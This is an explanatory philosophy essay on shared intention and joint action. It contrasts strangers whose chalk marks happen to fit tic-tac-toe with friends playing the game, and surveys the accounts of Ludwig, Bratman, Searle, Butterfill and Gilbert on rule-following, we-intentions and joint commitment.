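# Shared intention and rule-following in groups of agents

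## Acting by the same rules and acting together

In the philosophy of action, shared intention is whatever makes it true that several agents together intend to do something, as when two friends intend to paint a house together. Philosophers have argued for about four decades over what that is, though few doubt that people act together or that acting together differs from acting side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* frames the puzzle as what remains when we subtract what each person did from what they did together.

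People who play chess or hold an auction act by common rules, and those rules may be enough to make their separate acts something they do together. The rival view is that the people must also share an intention. Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher at Indiana University Bloomington, made the question more precise in 2014 with an analysis of games, which includes a case where marks are made that fit a game's rules but nobody is playing.

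### The strangers at the blackboard

Two people who never meet wander in and out of a room with a three-by-three grid on the blackboard. Each idly adds a mark now and then. By chance, the marks fit the rules of tic-tac-toe.

The rules that matter here are the Rules of Play, which cover the making of marks. There are four:

1. There are two players, one of whom makes only Xs and the other only Os.
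2. They take turns, with one mark to a turn.
3. Each mark goes into an empty square.
4. Play stops when three marks of one kind stand in a line, or when the grid is full.

Number the squares from 1 to 9, starting at the top left and going row by row. The strangers' visits might then run like this:

| Visit | Who comes in | Mark | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First stranger | X | 5 (centre) |
| 2 | Second stranger | O | 1 (top left) |
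| 3 | First stranger | X | 3 (top right) |
| 4 | Second stranger | O | 2 (top middle) |
| 5 | First stranger | X | 7 (bottom left) |

The Xs now run along a diagonal, and neither stranger adds another mark. The marks alternate, no square holds two, and they stop where a game would stop. A child who knew the game would have put the O in square 7 on the fourth visit to block the diagonal. The second stranger didn't, but the Rules of Play allow bad moves, so the sequence still fits them.

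The description "they put five marks on the grid, and the marks alternated" is true of the two strangers, and it would be just as true of two friends playing a game. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, calls such descriptions "cooperatively neutral", a term Ludwig adopts. A cooperatively neutral description states what several agents do and leaves open whether they do it with a joint intention. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) uses "travel together to Boston" in this way, so that it covers two people who happen to be on the same plane. An explanation of acting together needs such descriptions, because one that began with "they intend to play together", with "together" in its full sense, would assume what it was meant to explain.

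The plural "they" doesn't help tell the cases apart. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, point out that tiny leaves can block a drain although no single leaf blocks it. The leaves block it collectively, but leaves don't act. Similarly, the strangers collectively produced a finished grid, which neither produced alone, but it doesn't follow that they acted together.

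In a case that John Searle published in 1990, people scattered about a park run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. Searle then imagines the same people making the same movements as dancers in a piece for that park. Only the dancers are doing something together. Searle attributed the difference to something internal, the people's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this may be too quick, because some philosophers don't regard intention as an inner state. Still, the two cases suggest that a record of people's movements isn't enough to show whether they are acting together.

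### Intention, joint action, protocol, common knowledge

Bratman understands an intention as part of a plan. Suppose a woman plans to visit her sister in Boston next month. She has to work out how to get there, rule out options that conflict with the plan, such as buying a ticket to Paris instead, and keep to the plan unless she learns something new. Merely wanting to see her sister would not commit her to any of this. A shared intention similarly coordinates what people do and plan, and gives them a framework for bargaining over details. The strangers have no such shared intention; each intends, at most, to put chalk in a square.

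Joint action is something agents do together, as opposed to acting side by side. Ludwig, in his chapter of Fiebich's *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency* (2020), says that several people built a boat if each of them was a direct agent of the same boat-building, and he calls this "intentional" when they did it with a shared intention. Other writers use "joint action" for the intentional kind only. Some apparent disagreements about whether joint action needs a shared intention come only from this difference in usage, but not all of them do.

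A protocol is a set of rules that assigns each agent a role and specifies what each may do and when. The four Rules of Play are a very small protocol, with two roles and an order of turns.

Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Two friends at a blackboard normally have common knowledge that they are playing tic-tac-toe. The strangers don't, since they don't know of each other. Fiebich and Gallagher treat common knowledge of a shared goal as a crucial requirement for joint action, which would rule out the strangers. Others ask for less. Bratman gives conditions that he considers sufficient but not necessary for acting together, and these include the weaker condition that the participants' intentions be largely out in the open, where each could come to know them.

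Ludwig drops the requirement altogether. In Fiebich's volume he borrows an example from Cédric Paternotte: a hundred people each go out to demonstrate against racial inequality without knowing whether anybody else will come. They all turn up, and Ludwig says that they intentionally demonstrate together. Schönherr (2018), in *Lucky joint action*, describes people who each believe, wrongly, that the other's aims firmly support what they are doing. By luck the mismatch never comes to light, and Schönherr holds that they still act jointly, although common knowledge of their real intentions would have undermined the action. If he is right, people can act together while badly misjudging one another. So the strangers' ignorance of each other can't fully explain why they aren't playing, unless it is backed by an argument that Ludwig and Schönherr would resist.

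### Fitting a rule and following it

The strangers' marks accord with the Rules of Play, meaning that they fit the rules regardless of what produced them. Following a rule means conforming to it because it guides one's action, and neither stranger does this.

If someone writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and the rule is "add 2", then continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule and continuing with 13, 19, 20 doesn't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains. One can check this without knowing anything about the writer. But it doesn't show that the writer was following "add 2", since they may have copied the numbers from a row of doors.

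Boghossian (2008), in *Epistemic Rules*, argues that conforming to a rule is neither sufficient nor necessary for following it. It isn't sufficient because any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules, and nobody follows all of them. In the table of visits, the first stranger's Xs are in squares 5, 3 and 7, so the marks also fit a stricter game in which X may go only into odd-numbered squares. They also fit a game in which O must stay in the top row. If conforming to the rules of tic-tac-toe were enough to be playing it, the strangers would be playing these other games too.

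Conforming to a rule isn't necessary for following it either, because people make mistakes. According to Boghossian, someone following the rule "in situation C, do A" may fail to notice that C has come about, or may notice it and try to do A but fail. A player who aims for an empty square and smudges the chalk into a full one is still following the third Rule of Play, although the mark doesn't conform to it. The difference between what guides a player and what the player ends up doing matters for players who break a rule by mistake and, in a different way, for those who only pretend to keep it.

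An onlooker can use a rule to judge behaviour that the rule never guided. In Boghossian's example, a woman at roulette bets all her money on 36 because of a hunch. She isn't following any rule, but one can still criticise her belief as irrational. Likewise, a passer-by who finds the blackboard may remark that O should have blocked at square 7. The remark makes sense as a comment on the marks, even though the second stranger was never trying to block anything.

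Boghossian also warns against assuming that a person following a rule is the same as a calculator computing a function. He thinks the two notions have a common core, but that the one that applies to people is richer.

### Three grades of sharing rules

With accord and following apart, the phrase "they share the rules" turns out to cover three quite different situations.

In the weakest case, the pair's behaviour fits the rules and nothing more. This is mere accord, and the strangers are the example. It is the pair's behaviour that fits, since the first stranger's three Xs alone neither alternate nor fail to alternate. A protocol for two describes a pattern that takes two to produce, which is partly why it is tempting to credit the two with having done something together.

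The next case is separate following, in which each agent follows the rules for its own reasons. Suppose a tic-tac-toe website pairs two people, each of whom thinks the other is a program. One is passing the time before a train. The other wants to find out whether the player who goes second can always force a draw. Both follow the Rules of Play on purpose: they wait their turn, choose empty squares and stop when the game is over. They also respond to each other's moves. When two Xs threaten a diagonal, O blocks it. So the fit between their marks is not accidental, as it was with the strangers. But neither believes there is anyone on the other side to act with.

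The example involves a false belief, but the same point can be made without one. Bratman borrows a case from Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher of joint action, in which people walk alongside each other on a crowded sidewalk without colliding. Each adjusts to the others and expects them to adjust in turn, and all of this happens in plain view. Bratman calls this strategic interaction and says that it is not yet walking together. If every walker also followed a rule, such as "keep to the right", to avoid getting hurt, the crowd would move more smoothly, but it is hard to see why that would make the walk something they do together.

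The strongest grade is joint following. Two friends agree on a game and go to the blackboard, and each follows the Rules of Play as part of the game the two are playing. They might make the same five marks as the strangers, in the same order. Accounts differ on what it means to follow the rules as part of a game the two are playing. Ludwig holds that the rules of a game are constitutive, meaning that intentionally following them is what makes the activity that game. He argues that the players follow them jointly because each has a we-intention, an intention directed at what the group is to do.

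### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone thinks that mere accord is enough for joint action. The best evidence is that even the least demanding accounts require more. Butterfill and Sinigaglia try to define joint action without mentioning any state of the agents' minds, and they build their account on a notion of a collective goal that is broad enough to cover ants that farm fungus. Yet they still require some "state, structure or situation" that coordinates the actions in a way that would normally help to bring the outcome about. Nothing coordinates the strangers, so if the first had come in twice in a row and drawn two Xs, nothing would have corrected the mistake.

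Katherine Ritchie, who also writes in Fiebich's volume, does not require shared intentions in large organisations. She still requires members to share a goal and play roles in an organised structure. Those roles must be backed by norms and obligations, which excludes the parts of a car engine. The strangers also fail this test.

That leaves the difference between following rules separately and following them jointly, on which theorists disagree. Salomone-Sehr, in *Cooperation*, reports that many theorists believe people don't truly act together unless they share the relevant intentions, and conclude that all cooperative activity needs them. He argues that this conclusion is false. Ludwig claims that every case of cooperation involves shared intention. Fiebich, who edited the volume, calls accounts like Ludwig's internalist, because they are based on what goes on in the cooperating agents'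 minds, and accounts like Ritchie's externalist.

Asking what people would naturally say about the pair on the website probably would not settle the matter. Butterfill and Sinigaglia tried a similar case on their colleagues. Two hunters from villages on opposite sides of a mountain, each unaware of the other, shoot at the same bear at the same moment, and the two wounds together kill it. Two friends from a city do the same from a tree where they have been hiding together. Most readers will say that only the friends acted jointly, but some of the philosophers who heard the example insisted that the villagers did too, and others doubted that even the friends did. Butterfill and Sinigaglia met similar disagreement over nearly every contrast they proposed. An intuition about the website players is therefore weak evidence by itself, and each side needs an argument about what following the rules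 jointly would add.

A log of who did what and when may show that a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) coordinated perfectly under a common protocol, without showing whether they acted together. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, in *On Acting Together* (1990), held that a team must also be aware of and care about how the group's effort as a whole is going. Whether agents on a protocol meet a condition like that affects whether one should judge their conduct as one joint act or as many separate ones.

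## The view that players must jointly intend to follow the rules

On Ludwig's view, two people are playing tic-tac-toe only if they jointly intend to follow its rules. The case for this is easiest to see in a one-player game. Suppose a woman tidying a pack of cards happens to lay them out in an order that the rules of solitaire allow. She hasn't played solitaire, because she never intended to follow those rules. Tic-tac-toe takes two people, so if the strangers at the blackboard lacked an intention, it must be one that two people can have. Ludwig tries to say what that intention is without supposing that the two players form a third agent who has it.

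### A pattern and the intention to produce it

Ludwig's analysis of a game has two parts. The first is a pattern of activity, which covers every sequence of moves that accords with the rules. People can produce this pattern by accident, as the strangers did. The second part requires that the pattern come about because the participants have we-intentions to produce it. Jankovic and Ludwig (2022), in *Conventions and Status Functions*, add that in games like chess each player also aims at a winning position, though they leave open whether this is a requirement or only an ideal.

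Jankovic and Ludwig call activities like chess "essentially intentional" because, unlike falling, they can only be done on purpose. This is why Ludwig counts the rules of chess as constitutive. They describe the pattern that players have to produce on purpose for there to be a game of chess.

It also follows that any set of rules is constitutive of something. People can walk down a street without the rule "keep to the right", so the rule normally just regulates something they would do anyway. But if we define "right-walking" as walking down a street while intentionally keeping to the right, nobody can right-walk by accident, and the rule is constitutive of right-walking. We can do the same with any other rules by describing the pattern of behaviour that fits them and defining an activity as producing that pattern by intentionally following them. Jankovic and Ludwig's own example is Robert's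 Rules of Order, a manual of procedure for meetings. People can hold a meeting without it, but if a "parliamentary meeting" is one that people conduct by Robert's Rules, the rules are constitutive of parliamentary meetings.

Searle explains constitutive rules differently, as rules that typically have the form "X counts as Y in C", where C is a context. For example, attacking the opposing king when it has no escape counts as checkmate in chess. Jankovic and Ludwig think that Searle has misidentified these rules. A player can follow the rule that bishops move diagonally, but "this position counts as checkmate" isn't an instruction that anyone follows in order to play. It defines a word for a position that can arise only if the game already has rules. Ludwig's chapter *Constitutive Rules and Agency*, from his 2017 book on institutions, makes the same criticism.

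Searle's formula seems to fit other cases better. Two travellers without a chess set may use bottle tops, and it's natural to say that a bottle top counts as a pawn in their game. Jankovic and Ludwig also explain this case, by saying that the rules describe what a pawn does but leave open which objects do it, so the players have to settle on some. To say that a bottle top counts as a pawn is to report what they settled on.

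None of this proves that games require a joint intention. Since any rules are constitutive of some activity, the Rules of Play are also constitutive of a less demanding one, where two people follow the rules separately, as the pair on the website did. Ludwig therefore needs a reason to think that playing a game together is the more demanding activity. He draws it from cases where people all intend the same joint result, and achieve it, but still don't seem to be doing it together intentionally.

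### What each player has to intend

Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, starts from grammar. "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it, perhaps on different days. It can also mean that we sang it together, and then it may look as if some group did the singing. Ludwig argues that we can do without the group. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, that a sentence about an action implies that there was an event of some kind and that someone was its agent. If each of us sang separately, then for each of us there was a singing with one agent. If we sang together, there was a single event with several agents. Leaving out the reference to the anthem, Ludwig writes this as:

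(∃e)(singing(e) and [each x ∈ us] agent(e, x) and [only x ∈ us] agent(e, x))

In words, there is an event e that is a singing, each of us is an agent of it, and nobody else is. The only agents in the formula are individual people.

Ludwig takes "We intend to sing the national anthem" to mean that each of us intends that there be a singing of which we are all agents. But someone can intend a thing and see it happen without having carried out the intention. Suppose a host intends that Sue not drink too much at a party. If the host forgets his intention and Sue stays sober only because of a New Year's resolution, he hasn't carried it out. To carry it out, he has to do something that helps, such as hiding the bottles. In the same way, a singer who intends that the group sing has to contribute to the singing in roughly the way she planned.

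Even this isn't enough, as Ludwig shows with an example of two house painters. Both want to use the same brand of paint, but each wrongly believes that the other will insist on a rival brand. So each brings the preferred paint in a can from the rival brand, and secretly refills the other's can with the preferred paint. Each intends that they both use the preferred brand and acts to bring this about, and they do both use it. But they don't use it together intentionally, since each thinks he is fooling the other. Ludwig concludes that the painters lack an intention to act on a shared plan.

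Ludwig's final version is therefore roughly that someone has a we-intention when she intends to contribute to something that all members of the group bring about by a plan they share, and intends that this happen as a result of each of them having the same intention. The plan needn't be detailed, as long as everyone shares some plan at a suitable level of abstraction. The rules of a game fit this requirement well, since two people can share the Rules of Play without agreeing on any particular move.

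The painters were deceiving each other, but Ludwig gives a similar example without deceit in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a commentary on Bratman's 2014 book *Shared Agency*. Four neighbours have windows onto the same courtyard. Each knows that the other three are preparing the national anthem for an audition and practise at six with the windows open, but doesn't know that the others know this too. Each decides to sing along at six so that all four will sing together. They do, but according to Ludwig they don't sing together intentionally, because nobody's plan treats the others as being in on it.

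The website players resemble the neighbours. Neither player intends that the other's intention help produce the game, because each thinks the other is a program. For Ludwig, this intention is what joint following adds to separate following. His answer is clear, but the argument for it still relies on our agreeing that the neighbours are not singing together. Someone inclined to say that the website players are playing together might say that the neighbours are singing together too.

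### Searle's two classes of graduates

In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, Searle (2010) holds that intentions of the form "we intend to do such-and-such" are primitive, meaning that they cannot be analysed into intentions of the form "I intend". His best-known argument involves business school graduates who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, according to which people benefit everyone by pursuing their own interests.

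Searle compares two classes of graduates. In the first, each graduate intends to help humanity by being selfish and knows that the others intend the same, but acts without reference to anyone else. In the second, the graduates make a pact on graduation day to help humanity together by each going off and being selfish. The two classes might then have identical careers, but Searle says that only the class with the pact has a collective intention.

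He meant the example as an objection to Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, who in 1988 had tried to define we-intentions in terms of ordinary intentions. On their account, a person has a we-intention if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members of the group mutually believe this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the graduates without a pact seem to meet all three requirements, although they aren't cooperating.

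Searle holds that we-intentions are states of individual people. He rejects group minds, and he thinks that what a person intends can't depend on whether she is right about the world. So a man who is alone but hallucinates a helper can intend that "we" push a stalled car, and he then has a we-intention that he shares with no one.

Ludwig agrees with Searle about group minds and about mistakes, but he doesn't think we-intentions are a special kind of intention. Suppose a man is pushing a car and someone comes to help. His beliefs change, and he now intends to push the car with the other person. It seems odd to add that he has switched to a different kind of mental state. People also seem to decide whether to join others the same way they decide anything else. Ludwig therefore thinks the difference lies in what the man intends. The graduates without a pact pose no problem for him, because none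 of them intends that all of them do the helping.

Ludwig also offers a case that Searle's account seems to get wrong. Jules, Jim and Jill are inmates of three distant institutions. Each dreams that an angel has assigned them a part in blowing up the Golden Gate Bridge with accomplices who must remain unknown. They escape, plant explosives at different points on the bridge, and by coincidence set them off at about the same time. Each apparently has the kind of intention Searle describes, but they don't blow up the bridge together intentionally. According to Ludwig, this is because none of them has any way of thinking about the other two. If one organiser had recruited all three separately, each could have thought of "the people recruited for this job", and they would have blown up the bridge together intentionally.

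Two players on a website may know that they are playing a person but never learn who it is. Each can still think of the other as "my opponent in this game". On Ludwig's account that should be enough for a we-intention, so joint play doesn't require the players to know each other.

### Bratman and the trip to New York

Bratman starts from ordinary intentions of the form "I intend that we do this", but argues that it isn't enough for each person to have one. Suppose two people each intend that they go to New York together, but one plans to do it "in the Mafia sense", by throwing the other into the trunk of his car. His plan doesn't depend on what his victim intends. Bratman requires each person to intend that they go partly because of the other's intention, and by way of subplans that mesh. Ludwig excludes the case because the kidnapper doesn't intend the victim to be an agent of the trip.

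Subplans are the plans people make for carrying out an intention, and they mesh when all of them can succeed together. If two people intend to paint a house, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, their subplans don't mesh. In Bratman's 1993 version, two people share an intention to do something, which he calls J, if:

1. Each intends that they J.
2. Each intends that they J because of both intentions, in accordance with them, and by way of meshing subplans.
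3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

In *Shared Agency*, Bratman adds that each person's intention must depend on the other's persisting. Both must believe this, and also that they will succeed if their intentions persist. For them to act together, and not just intend to, their shared intention must lead to the act through each person's responses to what the other intends and does.

Ludwig argues that only the players' subplans for playing have to mesh, while those for winning may conflict. This is his response to the apparent counterexample of chess, in which each player makes plans that can succeed only if the other's fail. In his view, a plan to win doesn't interfere with anything the opponent does in order to play chess.

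Bratman came to offer his conditions only as sufficient, which limits their use in this dispute. Even if everyone who meets the conditions acts together, people who don't meet them might act together too. To show that players must share an intention, we need to know the minimum that sharing an intention involves, and Ludwig complains that Bratman hasn't told us. He remarks that the conditions would still be sufficient if we added that everybody is wearing an orange hat.

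Ludwig thinks that intentions like those in Bratman's first two conditions may be enough on their own. When the stakes are high, people can reasonably form such intentions with little confidence that they will succeed, or that the others will keep to theirs. If they succeed anyway, Ludwig thinks they have done it together intentionally. In his example, two partners in crime agree on a cover story. The police question them separately, and each comes to expect that the other will confess, but both stick to the story. Ludwig says they have frustrated the investigation together, though neither believed that the other was doing his part.

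Even the New York case is open to dispute. Butterfill's lecture *Joint Action* defends a simpler view against it. On this view, two people act jointly when each intends that they do something together and these intentions are suitably connected to what they do. If the kidnapping goes ahead, the victim's intention isn't what makes her travel, so the simpler view already doesn't count the trip as joint action. Butterfill offers other cases that he thinks are harder for this view. In one, two gangsters pull guns on each other at the same moment and each forces the other to walk. In another, two strangers stand in the aisle of an aeroplane, each expecting that the other won't move and intending that the two of them block the aisle.

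Both pairs intend a joint result and bring it about, but each person uses the other as a moving or stationary obstacle. These cases support Bratman's idea that people who act together must also intend to act through one another's intentions. The support isn't overwhelming, since at least two people told Butterfill that the gangsters were walking together in the full sense.

### Flip and chmess

In the notes to his 2014 analysis, Ludwig discusses two cases in which somebody seems to play a game without the intention he requires. In one, a person plays a card game called Flip without knowing it. This could happen if Ann and Ben agreed that Ann scores whenever Carol turns over a red card and Ben scores whenever she turns over a black one, while Carol thinks she is showing them a trick. Carol makes every move in the game, so one might say that she is playing it.

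A defender of Ludwig's analysis can reply that Ann and Ben are the players and that Carol has the role that dice have in backgammon. Her cards decide who wins, but she isn't following the rules of Flip. If someone insists that Carol is playing, the defender can say that "playing Flip" is then something a person can do by accident, and that the analysis covers only activities that people can't do by accident. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the thesis, which no longer covers everything that has rules and participants. One then has to argue separately that chess and tic-tac-toe require all of their players to play on purpose, though that is easy to believe of these two games.

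The other case involves chmess, a game like chess except that the king may move two squares. Suppose two beginners learn from a chess book that someone has altered to include this rule. They intend to play chess and have never heard of chmess, but they play chmess, apparently without intending to.

The answer depends on what the beginners intend. Each intends that the two of them follow the rules in the book, which are the rules of chmess. They therefore jointly intend to produce the pattern that they produce, and are wrong only about what other people call it. Similarly, a tourist who sets out to climb the hill in front of her climbs it intentionally even if she has its name wrong. The beginners do fail at something else they intended, which was to play the game that everyone else calls chess. The case suggests that players need a joint intention to follow the rules, but don't need an intention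 to play a game by a particular name.

If only one of the beginners had the altered book, the reply would work less well. The two would have different rules in mind and might not notice until one of them moved a king two squares. Whether they had been playing chess up to then depends on how closely play has to fit the rules. Ludwig distinguishes a strict and a ballpark reading of this requirement.

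### Is the explanation circular?

If playing chess is making certain moves with the intention of playing chess, then the word "chess" appears in its own definition. Ludwig avoids this circularity by separating the pattern of moves from the players' intention to produce it. One can describe the pattern without mentioning games or joint intentions.

A less obvious circularity is harder to avoid. Chess players intend to produce the pattern together and intentionally, not merely for it to occur. If we include this in the content of each player's intention, we lose the cooperatively neutral description that the explanation needs. Searle raised this objection to the suggestion that each graduate intends to do her part in a shared activity.

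Bratman's requirement of meshing subplans is one solution. Each person intends that the two of them act by way of both their intentions, with subplans that can succeed together. None of this uses "together" to mean joint intentional action. Ludwig calls the requirement one of the central insights of Bratman's account, and his own requirement of a shared plan is meant to serve the same purpose.

The difficulty is specifying how far the participants' subplans must mesh. Ludwig imagines Sue and Jake, who agree to paint half a house each but misunderstand where Jake is to start. They finish the house, and they seem to have painted it together intentionally, though their subplans didn't mesh completely. He also thinks that people can do a job together even if one of them occasionally undermines the other's contribution to avoid being outshone, as siblings might.

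But some mesh is not enough either. Two mafiosi from rival families in Miami each have orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York, and each knows that the other plans to invite him to the same deserted lot. Their subplans mesh until they reach the lot, but they don't share an intention to go to New York. Ludwig admits that it isn't clear how much mesh is needed. He suggests that people must intend to agree about their roles within some margin of error, at least when they act. If the only way to set that margin is to ask whether the people would still be acting together, the account is circular again. The problem is smaller for a game, because the rules specify each player's role.

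### Does the view ask too much of the players?

Under Bratman's 1993 conditions, each participant has intentions about the other's intentions and knows that the other has them too. Butterfill points out in his lecture that infants in their first year may be incapable of such knowledge. If sharing a smile with an infant is a joint action, then these conditions can't be necessary for joint action. Bratman can accept this, since he claims only that the conditions are sufficient, but Ludwig can't, because he holds that all cooperation involves shared intention.

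Ludwig can say that his own requirements are easier to meet. In an example from Jankovic and Ludwig, Alex holds out his hand to Farah without any reason to believe that she intends to shake it. They say that Alex can still rationally intend that he and Farah shake hands, as long as he doesn't believe that she lacks the matching intention. They argue that people with limited and imperfect reasoning can meet this condition but often can't achieve common knowledge. Still, even without a common knowledge requirement, Ludwig's finished formula for a we-intention is long and includes an intention about what everyone in the group intends.

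Ludwig's method suggests a further reply. Like Searle, he works out what a person intends by asking what would have to happen for the person to carry out the intention. Suppose John intends to fire a gun, but sets it off by accident while reaching into a drawer for scissors. He hasn't carried out his intention, because the intention didn't cause the firing. So even John's simple intention includes a condition about itself, though nobody supposes that he consciously thinks of this condition. The formula for a we-intention may likewise state what would count as success without describing anything that goes through a player's mind. This reply helps with the worry about the formula's length, but less with the worry about infants, who would presumably still need some grasp of other people as having intentions.

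The objection is weaker against a claim about games than against a claim about all joint action, because infants don't play games such as tic-tac-toe. A child who plays it with a friend can already keep track of whose turn it is and let the friend make their own marks. She plausibly intends that the two of them take turns, though turn-taking doesn't prove this, since the website players also took turns.

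### The rivals of the reductive strategy

Ludwig and Bratman explain shared intention in terms of individuals' ordinary attitudes. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) calls this the reductive strategy and compares it with two others. On the plural subject strategy, two people can have one intention between them, in the way that siblings have one mother. Twins in a three-legged race might have a single intention to win, and nothing exists here besides the twins and their intention. On the aggregate strategy, the group is a further thing with its own intentions. Butterfill compares such a group to a barrier that protesters form with their bodies. The barrier consists only of protesters, but it can survive when one leaves and another steps in.

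Bratman's general argument for preferring his approach is that if we can understand small-scale joint action without adding anything fundamentally new to individual planning, there is a presumption against adding it. Butterfill accepts that this counts against Searle, whose we-intentions are a new kind of attitude, but argues that one can develop the plural and aggregate strategies without such additions too. He thinks Ludwig's work on the grammar of plural sentences shows at most that our way of talking doesn't force us to believe in plural subjects, not that there are none.

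According to Butterfill, nobody has published a successful counterexample to Bratman's reductive conditions for shared intention in three decades. But he doesn't think this settles much. Reductive theorists disagree about whether shared intention always involves common knowledge, a disposition to help, and four other features. If we simplify each disagreement to a yes or no, there are 64 possible theories, and Butterfill thinks any of them could be developed coherently. When counterexamples are this scarce, we can't use their absence to determine which theory is correct.

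Butterfill proposes that people can make a theory of shared intention true of themselves by adopting it and acting accordingly. Two people facing a pile of dirty dishes might form the intentions that Bratman describes, or they might think of themselves as the plural subject of one intention and try to behave that way. If this makes a difference to what they think and do, he sees no reason to deny that the theory they have adopted is true of them. If he is right, two chess players could share an intention without having the we-intentions that Ludwig describes. That would count against Ludwig's account of shared intention, but not against his claim that players must share an intention, because they would still share one of some kind.

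Butterfill acknowledges a gap in the proposal. Two people who set out to live by a theory together may already need a shared intention to do so, and they can't have got that earlier intention by living by the theory. He suggests one might look for more basic forms of shared intention in evolution or child development, which most leading philosophical theories leave aside.

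## The view that members must be committed to one another

Ludwig and Bratman both explain shared intention by what each participant intends. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, argues that this can't be right, because two people can share an intention to do something even when neither of them still personally intends to do it.

In Gilbert's example, Ned and Olive set out to hike to the top of a hill. Ned soon realises that the top will be too much for him and decides to go only halfway, but he puts off telling Olive. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive says to the top. Gilbert thinks that Olive's answer is true, and that it would be true even if Olive had also secretly decided to turn back.

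Gilbert also argues from agreements. If Gina asks Harry whether they should go to the library this afternoon and he says "Sure", Gina can immediately tell someone that she and Harry intend to go. Bratman points out that a binding agreement doesn't guarantee that anyone intends to keep it, and concludes that an agreement isn't enough for a shared intention. Gilbert accepts his premise but concludes that a shared intention doesn't require matching personal intentions. They disagree about how much weight to give to the way people ordinarily talk. Someone who sides with Bratman could say that Ned and Olive still have an arrangement, since nobody has cancelled it, but no longer have an intention.

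On Gilbert's view, Ned and Olive share an intention because they have a joint commitment, which they made together and which neither can cancel alone.

### What José owes Marta

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, describes José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José suddenly stops halfway, Marta is in a position to demand an explanation, tell him to keep walking or rebuke him. It isn't obvious that a bystander could do the same. In Gilbert's terms, José owes it to Marta to keep walking. She doesn't mean that Marta would be right to rebuke him, since it might be better to ask first whether anything is wrong.

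José can't simply announce that he is going home, either. He needs Marta's agreement to leave without fault. In a similar case from Gilbert's earlier paper, Queenie is walking to the shops with Rom when she says she won't go any further. Rom may well think that she can't just decide that, and would explain that they are on their way to the shops. Gilbert regards this explanation as complete, which suggests that the need for Rom's agreement comes from the shared intention itself. People can make other arrangements in advance. For example, Queenie might have warned Rom that she would stop whenever she felt like it.

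Matching intentions don't obviously give Marta or Rom this standing. People can normally drop their own intentions without asking anyone.

According to Gilbert, people form a joint commitment by openly expressing to each other that they are ready for it, in conditions of common knowledge. They needn't agree explicitly. If someone tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, they might just exchange pleased glances and start working out the details. Once they are committed, there is something they ought to do collectively, and one person's change of mood isn't enough to outweigh this. They are committed to pursuing a goal "as a body", which means that their combined actions should resemble those of a single person with that goal. On this account, people act together when each acts in light of such a commitment in order to help fulfil it.

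The account also explains why Marta has standing to demand that José keep walking. The two of them jointly settled what each ought to do, so she is demanding something that is, in a sense, hers.

Suppose one of the two friends at the blackboard walks off after the third move. On Gilbert's account, the other can complain because they had committed themselves to a game. If one of the website players closes the browser mid-game, the other has no such complaint. Each thinks the other is a program, so neither has expressed readiness to anyone, and leaving breaks no commitment. The account also excludes Paternotte's hundred demonstrators because they lack common knowledge, though Ludwig counts them as acting together.

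In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert argues that our everyday concept of a social rule has joint commitment at its core too. If she is right, it is misleading to ask whether shared rules are enough for joint action without a further bond between the participants. A group that has a rule in her sense already has that bond, whereas the website players merely follow the same rule.

### Are these ordinary moral obligations?

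Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he denies that acting together requires them. He explains these obligations by a moral principle from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, roughly that we should live up to expectations we have intentionally created in others. On this account, José ought not to abandon Marta because he led her to count on his company.

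If members' obligations to one another are moral obligations, they should disappear when the joint action is immoral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bratman's case of a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village. The plunderer can't be morally obliged to search harder for loot, so the pillager isn't entitled to demand that he do so, but they are still raiding the village together.

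Gilbert replies that the plunderer does have an obligation to the pillager, but not a moral one. The two settled together what each was to do, which gives the pillager standing to demand that the plunderer do his share. The pillager still shouldn't make the demand, and the plunderer shouldn't give in to it. Gilbert thinks that even someone whose partners forced him to join has such an obligation.

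This reply is consistent, but it makes the obligations harder to detect. We have to ask whether a complaint from the pillager would be in order, rather than whether the plunderer has any good reason to keep looting, and people may not agree about the complaint. *Intuitions about joint commitment* tested a large sample of people with no stake in the theory, using controlled scenarios. It reports hints of a link between commitment and joint action, but no evidence that commitment is essential to it, at least from the agents' own perspective. It concludes that intuitions alone may be a poor basis for theories of joint action, which also weakens the support that Gilbert gets from Olive and Rom.

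Another suggestion is that José has in effect promised Marta to walk with her, which would explain why only Marta can release him. But it is doubtful that a promise to help with a raid binds anyone, so promises may not provide obligations as independent of morality as Gilbert's. She also thinks that joint commitment explains the obligations of agreements, rather than the reverse, because an agreement is itself a kind of joint commitment. This answers the objection only for those who accept her analysis of agreements.

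Many philosophers think the ban on unilateral withdrawal is too strong. One alternative is that each participant may drop the plan when circumstances change, and the others must accept this unless they think dropping it was a mistake. Gilbert can allow for such cases by saying that the participants had a special understanding from the start. For instance, two acquaintances who fall into step on Fifth Avenue understand that either can stop at any time. But the more often she needs this explanation, the less we can learn from her general rule about how people act together.

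The view may also be circular. Expressing readiness to one another looks like something people do together, and if so it would already require a joint commitment.

### The party in the group chat

When a group has more than two members, we also need to know who is committed to whom. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) develops a logic to track this. In its example, Alex uses a group chat to invite Baldo and Carla to a small party, and Baldo says he will come. If Carla says she can't, she has committed herself to staying away, and she can't expect there to be room if she turns up. If she doesn't reply, she has no commitment either way.

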